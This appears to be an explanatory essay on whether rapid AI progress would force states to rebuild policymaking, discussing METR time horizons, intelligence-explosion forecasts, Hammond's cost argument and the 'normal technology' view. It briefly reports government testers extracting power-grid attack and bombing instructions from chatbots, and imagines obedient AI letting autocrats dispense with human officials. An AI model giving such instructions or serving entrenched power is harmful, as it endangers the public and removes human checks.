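# Would rapid AI progress force democracies and autocracies to change how they make policy?

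## How governments decide, and what fast AI progress asks of them

Policymaking includes noticing a public problem, deciding what to do about it, carrying out the decision and correcting it. In most states this takes years. AI systems now improve noticeably within months, and some researchers, officials and company leaders have begun to ask whether governments can keep making decisions the way they do now. Some believe that fast enough AI progress would force states to rebuild how they make policy. Others expect existing institutions to adapt, much as they did to railways and the internet. Still others would slow AI progress so that governments do not have to make policy faster. The dispute covers autocracies as well as democracies, since a ruler with no parliament to persuade still has to find out what is happening and get officials to act on it.

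### The stages of policymaking

Lead in petrol is a fairly ordinary example of the path. American companies began selling petrol with a lead compound in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Noticing the harm took about four decades. In the 1960s scientists measured lead in seawater, polar ice and human blood and found far more than natural sources could explain. Congress then held hearings to deliberate, and reached agreement in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power over fuel additives that endanger health. The agency set limits on lead in 1973. Makers of the additive sued, and a panel of three judges struck the limits down, but the full appeals court restored them in 1976 by five votes to four.

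Refineries carried out the policy by cutting the lead in their petrol year by year. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the amount of lead in the petrol sold. That finding mattered for the last stage, correcting the policy. The agency was considering looser limits in 1982, but in 1985 it tightened them by about 90%. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

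Policymaking has four stages (notice, deliberate and agree, carry out, correct), which overlap in practice. A court can send a policy back from the third stage to the second, and correcting a policy well depends on someone still noticing problems after the law has passed.

Children breathed lead for the twenty-six years between the statute and the ban, but not all of that delay was wasted. The lawsuit made the agency defend its evidence against opponents who wanted it to fail, and the resulting limits bound an industry that had fought them. Democracies build in this kind of delay on purpose, through second chambers, committee hearings, public comment periods, judicial review, and special majorities for changing a constitution. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft US constitution in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), argued that quick decisions in a legislature did harm more often than good, because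 quarrels between parties make people examine a plan more carefully and restrain the majority. Slow procedures also help build consent. In a review of the literature on AI and democratic institutions, Hakuzimana, Adekoya and Kubiak describe democratic authority as accumulating slowly, through procedures in which people take part. Those who lose a vote are more likely to obey the result if they had a real chance to change it. The same review lists speed against accountability among the trade-offs that governments cannot escape, and it is hard to see how a faster hearing could give opponents as much time to find flaws.

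### Rule by many and rule by few

Democracies are the main example of many-person governance, in which decisions need the consent of many people through elections, legislatures, courts and open debate. Autocracies are the main example of few-person governance, in which one leader or a small group can decide without wider consent.

These are the ends of a scale. Hamilton wanted a slow legislature and a fast executive in the same constitution, with a single president who could act with energy and secrecy. Most democracies leave interest rates to a central bank committee of about a dozen people, and nearly all let the executive take emergency measures first and answer for them afterwards. At the other end, China's legislature publishes draft laws for public comment, although the Communist Party's leadership keeps the final say. In between, some states hold real elections, but the winners face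 weak courts and a compliant press. A country's place on the scale can also vary by subject. In nearly every country, fewer people decide on war than on school budgets.

### What would count as restructuring

Here, restructuring means a lasting change in who makes policy, what procedure they follow, how fast they decide, or whom they answer to. A new rule made by the old procedure, such as Congress's ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles, does not count. Congress did restructure policymaking on a small scale in 1970, when it gave an agency control of fuel additives, because the agency's experts could then decide something that had previously required a statute. An emergency power that lapses after three months does not count either, but one that parliament renews every three months for a decade probably does.

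Writers on democracy and technology often use looser terms. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one chapter sorts reforms into repairing, reviving and upgrading democracy. Repairing means restoring safeguards such as transparency and the rule of law, which mostly returns a state to its existing procedures. Upgrading includes new voting methods and letting residents allocate part of a public budget. These changes count as restructuring if the results bind the government, but not if they are only advisory.

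The word "force" needs more care, since people who say that AI will force governments to change may mean any of three things.

In the mildest sense of "force", which concerns **performance**, the old procedures start to produce worse decisions than some available alternative would. This sense is the mildest because a state can make bad decisions for a very long time. The United States, for example, could have dealt with lead sooner, but nothing compelled it to. Worse performance gives a government a reason to change, but the government may not act on it.

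Competition forces change when states that keep the old procedures lose out in war, trade or influence to states that drop them. In eighteenth-century Poland-Lithuania, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. Reformers abolished this veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country between them. The example only partly supports the point, because these neighbours had worked to preserve the veto, since a paralysed Poland suited them. To show that AI exerts this pressure, one would have to identify a rival that decides better or faster and gains from it.

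**Displacement** occurs when the formal procedures stay the same but the decisions move elsewhere. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot described how the Crown kept its ceremonies and most of its legal powers, but the cabinet had come to govern. With AI, decisions might move to the executive, to the companies that build the systems, or to the systems themselves. Displacement counts as restructuring because it changes who decides, even if nobody amends a law, and it is the easiest kind to miss.

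A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone could consistently think that parliaments will handle AI poorly, that no rival state will handle it better, and that power will still drift to a few companies.

### How fast AI is moving

All of this depends on pace, and the most widely quoted measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form the curve is

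p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time a human expert needs, and b how steeply success falls off. The horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon is therefore a statement about difficulty. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, and in fact it usually finishes several times faster than the human.

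METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of roughly an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and, if the trend held, about a hundredfold over the two-year term of a US Congress.

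ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis behind that figure while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress is therefore more reliable than the estimated level. But the trend could also be distorted if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

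The bigger doubt is that the tasks, unlike governing, are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can mark. METR has started adding tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI tests produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models scoring philosophical arguments did worse than people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds to the doubt with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. For the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, Naam reconstructs a benchmark-based figure of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate from internal work, which is about twelve minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about nine. Naam's figure is an extrapolation from another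 index, and critics have replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Even with a generous allowance for that, the gap is large, and a legislator should not read "27 hours" to mean that AI can do more than a day of any professional's work.

METR's other November paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses whether progress is speeding up at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The evaluators spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. On the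 main benchmark index the ratio was 1.9, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the coming year.

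In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who build models of AI progress at the AI Futures Project, all now expect that in 2027 AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team working without AI. Before this update, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. They have in mind an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress arrive in years or less.

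Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves noticing, the first stage of policymaking, partly in the hands of the company that a government might want to regulate.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its newest model did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational effort. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind,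 later told the *Financial Times* in an interview on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the process runs without people.

The two statements can both be true. AI assistance might have kept the index rising at its earlier rate when it would otherwise have slowed, or it might have mattered more for the models that came after the October report. The disagreement with METR is over whether already fast progress is accelerating. An intelligence explosion would require that acceleration, but the more modest worry that AI changes faster than a legislature can follow applies even if progress only continues at its current rate.

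### The pacing problem

That modest worry predates today's AI. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the law meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a 2011 book on the problem, whose prominent cases include biotechnology and nanotechnology. Pournaras and colleagues make the same complaint about AI, and Hakuzimana and colleagues call it the "exponential gap", a phrase they take from the political scientists Kees van Kersbergen and Barbara Vis.

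David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting sooner does not solve the problem. Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Leaded petrol followed the same course. In 1926 a committee reporting to the US Surgeon General found no good grounds to prohibit it, when prohibition would have cost very little. By 1970 car makers had designed engines around it.

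One can write the dilemma as a timetable. Let E be the date when the evidence is good enough to act on, P the time that policymaking takes, and L the last date at which changing course is still affordable. A government manages if

E + P ≤ L

Fast AI progress can bring L forward, because companies and public agencies come to depend on systems that nobody has studied for long. It can also bring E forward, because millions of users find faults quickly, so speed by itself does not break the inequality. The problem arises under asymmetric acceleration, when technology speeds up but human thought, learning and institutional timetables do not, so L comes sooner while P stays the same. A state in that position can look for evidence earlier through testing and disclosure, delay L by slowing the technology, or shorten P. Some ways of shortening P, such as hiring more staff or adding parliamentary sittings,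 leave the procedure intact, while others change it by removing a vote, a hearing or a court's right to review.

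## Why some hold that policymaking would have to be rebuilt

Some writers think that extra staff, longer sittings and earlier testing would not be nearly enough if AI progressed rapidly, for two separate reasons. The first is that technology would advance so quickly that people and their institutions could not keep up, however hard they worked. The second is that the costs of finding things out, making deals and checking on people shaped modern states, and AI will change those costs.

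Neither argument depends on the other. Speed would be a problem even if all AI did was make inventions arrive sooner, and cheap AI agents could disrupt the work of courts and regulators even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest version of the speed argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, which studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. They compare the growth of human and AI research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into new science and technology. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, grows much faster.

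They get their figure from two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these give

2.5 × 10 = 25

If companies used all these gains to run more copies of an equally able AI researcher, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is an underestimate because companies can also run smarter models, and because improvements made after a model's main training might add another factor of three.

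This growth changes little until AI does about as much of the world's research as humans do, which the two expect within twenty years and possibly well within ten. From then on, total research effort grows at the same rate as AI research effort. They were writing in March 2025, when AI's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, roughly half as fast as now.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. The estimate uses a standard model from the economics of growth, in which extra research becomes less productive because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and people working in parallel get in each other's way. A rough check gives a similar number. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about fifty-fold over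 a century anyway, and doing that century's work in a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort, or roughly a 500-fold increase.

The projected growth is far larger than that. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already hit their limits by the time AI matches human researchers, and efficiency gains slow. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The faster scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind the next AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give that loop roughly even odds, but they think that without it a century of progress in a decade is still more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

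### Why people would fall behind

Faster technology would trouble governments because it would not speed up everything equally. If everything sped up tenfold, including elections, arguments and sleep, the same history would only take less time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such rapid change by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, is over in 31 hours. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

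Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. Most of the president's advisers did lean towards air strikes at first, and it took several days of argument to persuade them to support a naval blockade.

In their other thought experiment, the century keeps its normal length, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This is less dramatic than the missile crisis but closer to how governments work, because most policymaking consists of reading, drafting and sitting in meetings. People would have about a tenth of the usual time for all of it.

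Institutions also have fixed schedules that extra effort can't shorten. In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their main COVID-19 vaccine trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers met to discuss them almost a month later, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. If change came ten times faster, as much would happen in those fifteen days as now happens in 150. An agency could shorten the notice, but the notice exists to give outsiders time to prepare their objections.

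Correction, the last stage of policymaking, would probably suffer most. Governments learn largely by trial and error, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would be too slow. If change came ten times faster, 260 years' worth of it would occur in the 26 years that Americans waited for the ban on leaded petrol.

Even so, the two authors do not say that states must change who decides. They say nobody can assume that institutions designed for slower change will cope. They recommend that governments prepare, for example by letting civil servants use the best AI models, or by agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Much of this would leave existing procedures intact.

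Their colleague Tom Davidson goes further in Gultasli's 2026 interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50%. He imagines replaying the crises of the past century with democratic governments moving ten times more slowly relative to events, as if a decision that took a day had taken ten. Democracies could respond by handing power to a trusted leader who can act quickly, which he considers extremely dangerous. He would much rather build AI deeply into democratic institutions. For example, AI systems acting for Britain and Germany might explore thousands of versions of an arms agreement and draft one within a day for the two governments to accept or reject.

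Both would restructure policymaking, the first by changing who decides and the second by changing the procedure. Even if ministers still signed the treaty, the diplomats and officials who used to shape its terms over several months would no longer do so. Davidson also thinks a coordinated pause in AI development may become necessary. But if AI does speed up as he expects, he sees no good way to handle it without changing how policy is made.

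Gultasli's interview also covers the difficulty of noticing rapid AI progress. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, and anyone can see them going up. Better algorithms need neither, so a company's AI could improve very quickly without outsiders knowing, particularly if the company kept its best systems for its own research. A faster parliament would not help in that case, because the evidence would arrive late.

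### What 39 months would contain

The European Union's AI Act shows what these speeds would mean for an actual law. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later. If technology were moving ten times faster than it has historically, those months would contain

39.3 months × 10 = 393 months, or about 33 years

of change at the old pace. Thirty-three years before the Act entered into force, the World Wide Web had just opened to the public. It would be as if legislators had started drafting rules for the computers of 1991 and finished in the age of chatbots.

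The other sum uses the rate at which AI's time horizon is growing now:

39.3 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 11 doublings

Eleven doublings multiply the time horizon by about 2,000. At the seven-month doubling rate of early 2025, the same period would contain between five and six doublings, or roughly a fifty-fold increase.

These calculations are easy to over-interpret. The tenfold speed-up is a forecast, and METR's best estimate for Anthropic's recent acceleration is only about twofold. The time horizon mostly measures software tasks, so a horizon 2,000 times longer does not give a parliament 2,000 times as many problems, and a law does not go out of date each time the horizon doubles. The AI Act was halfway through the legislative process when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The original draft had missed the most important development in the field, but legislators used the ordinary procedure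 to add rules for general-purpose models before they finished.

More importantly, the EU's legislative procedure can take much less than the AI Act's 39 months. In the spring of 2021 the EU used it to create its COVID-19 travel certificate, going from proposal to adoption in under three months. That measure was much simpler, and governments badly wanted it before the summer holidays. The time the AI Act took therefore reflects disagreement and a lack of urgency as well as a slow procedure. On the other hand, the 39 months end at the Act's entry into force, and most of its duties were to apply only two years later.

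### Speed against procedure

In *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, van Kersbergen and Vis (2022) make a version of the speed argument that doesn't assume AI will do research. Social acceleration is their term for technology, society and the pace of life all changing faster and faster. They argue that it puts more new problems on the political agenda and makes people want quick solutions, but democratic politics is slow. A government can decide faster by being less democratic, or it can keep its procedures and solve fewer problems. Hakuzimana and colleagues credit them with the term "temporal mismatch" for the pacing problem.

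A parliament that sits for 150 days a year and takes up 50 serious matters can give each of them three days. If the number rose to 500, each would get less than a third of a day.

In a later research plan, *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, van Kersbergen explains why legislatures would lose more than other branches of government. Legislators make rules for the future, judges rule on what has already happened, and executives deal with the present. Faster change makes the future harder to predict, so legislators find it harder to write general rules that will last. They also find it harder to spot which problems will matter and to define them well enough to solve. Power then tends to move towards executives and courts. Van Kersbergen sees the growth of independent regulators, international bodies and public-private networks partly as an attempt to decide faster, one that has weakened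 accountability. The previous section called this kind of shift displacement, and if he is right, it began long before AI became a concern.

None of this shows that democracies must be rebuilt. Van Kersbergen and Vis present Denmark and the Netherlands as governments that responded to acceleration quickly and effectively by digitalising, and they are looking for effective and democratic ways out of the dilemma. Van Kersbergen calls technology's influence on politics "neither exclusive nor deterministic". The dilemma is a plausible mechanism, but little measurement supports it so far. Van Kersbergen complains that the theory of social acceleration relies too much on anecdotes, and he plans to measure the effect properly in eight democracies.

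*Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* offers the reply that political actors can shape the tempo of democracy and should treat it as a matter of design. That makes the dilemma less rigid, but a lasting change in how fast a legislature decides is still restructuring, even if the legislature chooses it freely.

### Would speed trouble autocracies too?

Van Kersbergen and Vis write only about democracies. The case for extending the speed argument to autocracies is that autocrats have human brains too. In the compressed missile crisis, Khrushchev has the same 31 hours as Kennedy, and Arkhipov serves in the navy of a one-party state. If a single ruler has to decide more and more questions, that ruler's waking hours limit how many can be decided. Autocracies also have fixed schedules. China's government works to five-year plans, and at tenfold speed each plan would have to cover fifty years' worth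 of change.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes how AI could change autocracies from the inside. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and administrators, who can desert them. If obedient AI systems did those jobs, the ruler would no longer need these people's loyalty. The same person would be in charge but would answer to fewer people, which counts as restructuring. But a ruler might choose this to gain power, whether or not the pace of technology required it. The speed argument gives good reason to think that autocracies would make worse decisions when events move faster, but less reason to think they would have to change who makes those decisions.

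### Bottlenecks in the physical world

The most serious objection to the speed argument is that research takes more than thinking. Drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, particle physicists need accelerators, and engineers have to build pilot plants. If the supply of thinking grows a million-fold while laboratories grow at their usual rate, most of the extra thinking will be of little use.

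MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would keep progress below what their simple model predicts, but they don't think it would prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade. They point out that the slowest field doesn't determine the average rate, so even if medicine and particle physics stood still, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology might still add up to a century's worth. They also expect researchers to get far more out of each experiment, since AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing it and analysing the results. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required growth in research effort another tenfold, to about 10,000-fold, and even the conservative scenario gives a thousand times more than that.

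The tenfold allowance is not very convincing because it assumes that more thinking can make up for physical limits. If a laboratory can run only a thousand tests a year, it gets only a thousand results, however carefully AI chooses the tests. A better reply is that well-chosen tests yield more information, though nobody knows how much more.

The point about averages is correct, but it makes the argument less relevant to government. A century of progress in pure mathematics would not give a parliament a century's worth of new problems. Governments mostly deal with technology once people are using it, and new drugs, reactors and robots reach people only after slow physical stages. Software doesn't need a factory, so a new way to break into computers, manipulate voters or trade in financial markets can go from idea to worldwide use in days. The speed argument is therefore strong for cybersecurity,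 finance, online persuasion and AI itself, and considerably weaker for medicine, energy and housing. Someone who accepts it might reasonably want to rebuild policymaking only for the first group.

### The state as a way of saving costs

The cost argument comes mainly from Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. He set it out in a series of essays, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), which begins with transaction costs, the costs of finding information, striking bargains, and monitoring and enforcing them. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. If a company could find reliable outside contractors and check their work for free, it would have little reason to employ anyone. Because it can't, it hires staff and managers to supervise them.

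Hammond explains the state in the same way. People who live near a factory could in principle own the rights to the air and sell some of them to the factory. In practice thousands of residents would have to find each other, agree on a price and keep an eye on the chimney. It is cheaper for a government to tax the pollution. Put simply, a task falls to the state when

cost through the state < cost through private agreement

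where both sides include the costs of bargaining and monitoring. AI could lower both. An inspector could watch every chimney at once, and the residents could send AI agents to negotiate for them. If one side falls faster than the other, some tasks will end up on the wrong side of the line. Hammond's central claim is that the basic institutions Americans inherited from the early twentieth century suited the transaction costs of that time, and that AI will dislodge them. He expects the US government of 2040 to look as strange to people today as the government of the 1940s would have looked to people from before industrialisation.

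His modern example, in the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*, is ride-hailing. Cities used to license taxis because a passenger on the pavement could not tell a good driver from a bad one or compare fares. Then smartphones made it easy to find a driver, and ratings partly replaced licences as a check on quality. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Hammond calls this a small change of regime, because control of the market moved from a public commission to competing private companies.

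Hammond thinks AI could do the same to much of government. Filing a lawsuit, disputing a tax bill or setting up a complicated partnership would cost almost nothing with an AI agent, but the number of judges and auditors would stay about the same. He compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests knocks a website offline. He raised this worry again in an interview for Forethought's podcast. People with ordinary disputes would turn to private arbitration, and shoppers would trust private safety ratings more than government inspectors. Courts and regulators would decide less and less, even if nobody abolished them.

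Hammond thinks governments should use AI too, but he expects liberal governments to lose ground anyway, because private companies adopt AI much faster and constitutions forbid governments to do some things that companies may do. For example, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still protect US defendants from having to give evidence against themselves. But an employer could secretly film an employee's face to check for lies, and the US law restricting lie detector tests at work would be very hard to enforce.

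That second reason does not apply to autocracies, which have fewer legal limits on what they may monitor, but it has also become easier for their subjects to organise. Hammond notes that China's leaders studied the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings organised partly online, and responded with much more internet surveillance. Weaker states went through crises, and some regimes fell. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules requiring user verification and security reviews for models like ChatGPT.

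This history only partly supports the argument about transaction costs. It suggests that autocracies cannot ignore a fall in those costs, but China mostly adapted its policymaking rather than restructuring it. The same party stayed in charge and made decisions in much the same way, with better tools.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond developed the argument with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). The paper examines what would happen to government if AI could do most intellectual work as well as a highly skilled adult. It borrows a framework from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

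In this framework, liberty depends on a balance of power between the state and society. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic, while one much weaker is effectively absent and cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. Free countries are in the corridor between these extremes. The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralised but orderly, with Afghanistan, where the state has always struggled to control the mountains and the clans.

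AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A state that could watch everyone would drift towards despotism. If powerful AI spread faster among citizens, companies and criminals than within government, the state could lose its authority. The outcome depends on the balance between state and society, so a country could leave the corridor even if AI made its government much more capable.

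Bullock and colleagues expect the change to come through three channels, the first being officials' everyday decisions. Laws often rely on officials not to enforce them to the letter. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Police officers rarely enforce this rule when the junction is empty, but the software made every instance visible. If AI enforced all rules this way, many laws would become harsher without anyone voting to change them.

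Government agencies would change as well. A system that handles every case, with a few people in charge of it, could replace the officials who meet claimants and use judgment. That might be faster and more consistent, and perhaps fairer. But it would also leave fewer people able to resist a policy, because when thousands of officials have to carry one out, some of them will object, delay or leak. Bullock and his co-authors warn that without deliberate safeguards, very few people would end up making the decisions.

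AI could also change how citizens' wishes reach the government. Researchers have begun to build "digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular person would vote on a policy. If a twin got its owner's view right 99% of the time, the owner might reasonably let it answer thousands of questions that no citizen has time to study. Elected representatives could then end up supervising the system instead of speaking for voters. The paper raises concerns that such twins could be inaccurate or open to manipulation, and that people might lose something by no longer taking part themselves.

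All three channels would change who makes decisions or the procedure they follow. The first two could do so without a new law, and they would also work in an autocracy, since every ruler depends on officials. Their effect would in some ways be greater there, because foot-dragging by officials is one of the few checks on an autocrat. The digital twins matter less where the government doesn't take instructions from voters.

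Bullock and colleagues are more cautious than Hammond about how soon this would happen. They expect institutions to take a long time to make use of what AI can do. In one of their examples, a model picked out fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Slow adoption gives everyone more time, but this helps a government less if the people it regulates adopt AI quickly.

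### How much the history proves

Much of the cost argument's persuasive power comes from loose history. The first essay of *AI and Leviathan* compares AI to the printing press, which Hammond links to the English Civil War of the 1640s. As printing spread, people came across new religious and political ideas, discovered others who shared them and organised against the Church and the Crown. He dates the near-collapse of censorship to 1643 and describes a few years of escalation ending in mass violence and the king's execution.

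The dates fit less well than this suggests. English censorship broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the royal court that enforced it, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. So the political crisis began before censorship broke down, although the flood of pamphlets that followed surely made it worse. Printing had been in Europe for nearly two centuries by then, which gave institutions a long time to adapt. China had printed books on a large scale since about the eleventh century, yet its imperial system lasted until 1912. Hammond calls the causes of the war complex. Since printing contributed to a revolution in one country and coexisted with an empire in another, we can infer little from it about what AI would force a government to do.

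Ride-hailing is a better example, but Hammond's account of it ends too early. New York's old institutions lost control for several years, then regained much of it. The taxi commission never went away, and the app companies' drivers needed its licences all along. In 2018 the city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars, and the commission set minimum pay for the drivers.

A study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which Hammond cites, provides stronger evidence. They looked at the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, when railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times. This let them separate the effect of the new technology from other changes. The bureaucracy grew where politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. Elsewhere, the state stayed small and relied on personal networks of trust.

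This is good evidence that transaction costs shape states, but it doesn't support Hammond's forecast about the direction. Cheaper monitoring made the American state bigger, while he expects AI to leave liberal governments weaker. He argues that constitutional limits and slow adoption will hold governments back this time. That may be right, but the outcome then depends on laws and habits that governments can change. Bullock and colleagues describe how democracies met the unrest of the industrial age with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. Many also gave the vote to far more people. This was a large-scale restructuring because it changed whom governments answered to, and in Britain Parliament did it through ordinary Acts.

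## Why others hold that existing institutions can adapt

Britain's Parliament widened the vote without being replaced, and many writers expect governments to cope with AI in a similar way. They hold two different views that people often confuse. Some think AI will change society too slowly to overwhelm a government, however quickly the models improve. Others accept that change could be very fast but think governments can reform themselves in time. Evidence that AI was transforming whole economies within a few years would badly weaken the first view. Writers who hold the second already expect such change, and their difficulty is getting the reforms passed.

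### Capability and diffusion

The best-known doubters are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they don't deny that AI will matter a great deal. They argue that its effects depend on steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and people and organisations then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss each other's work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

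Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economist Paul David's history of electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work to match, about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. A better motor would probably not have sped this up much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large gains from AI to take decades for similar reasons.

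If they are right, most governments have time. In the timetable E + P ≤ L, slow diffusion makes L, the last date at which changing course is still manageable, later because society takes longer to become dependent on AI. Legislators can also see the problems that arise at the first firms to use AI before those problems reach everyone else. So Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligent AI. They want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

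Adoption since then looks quick or slow depending on the measure. By October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI counted about 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of humanity. Electricity spread far more slowly. But the number of users doesn't show how much they rely on AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still considers the adoption of these tools entirely ordinary, and even boring. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with daily work at OpenAI and Google also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

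However, slow diffusion delays only the harms that depend on widespread adoption. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, describes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and tested four leading chatbots. In less than twelve hours, they obtained usable instructions for attacking the power grid and carrying out a bombing. A single attacker could use such instructions even if businesses were slow to adopt AI. AI research is another exception, because the companies that build the models can start using them at once.

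Narayanan now makes an explicit exception of this kind. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

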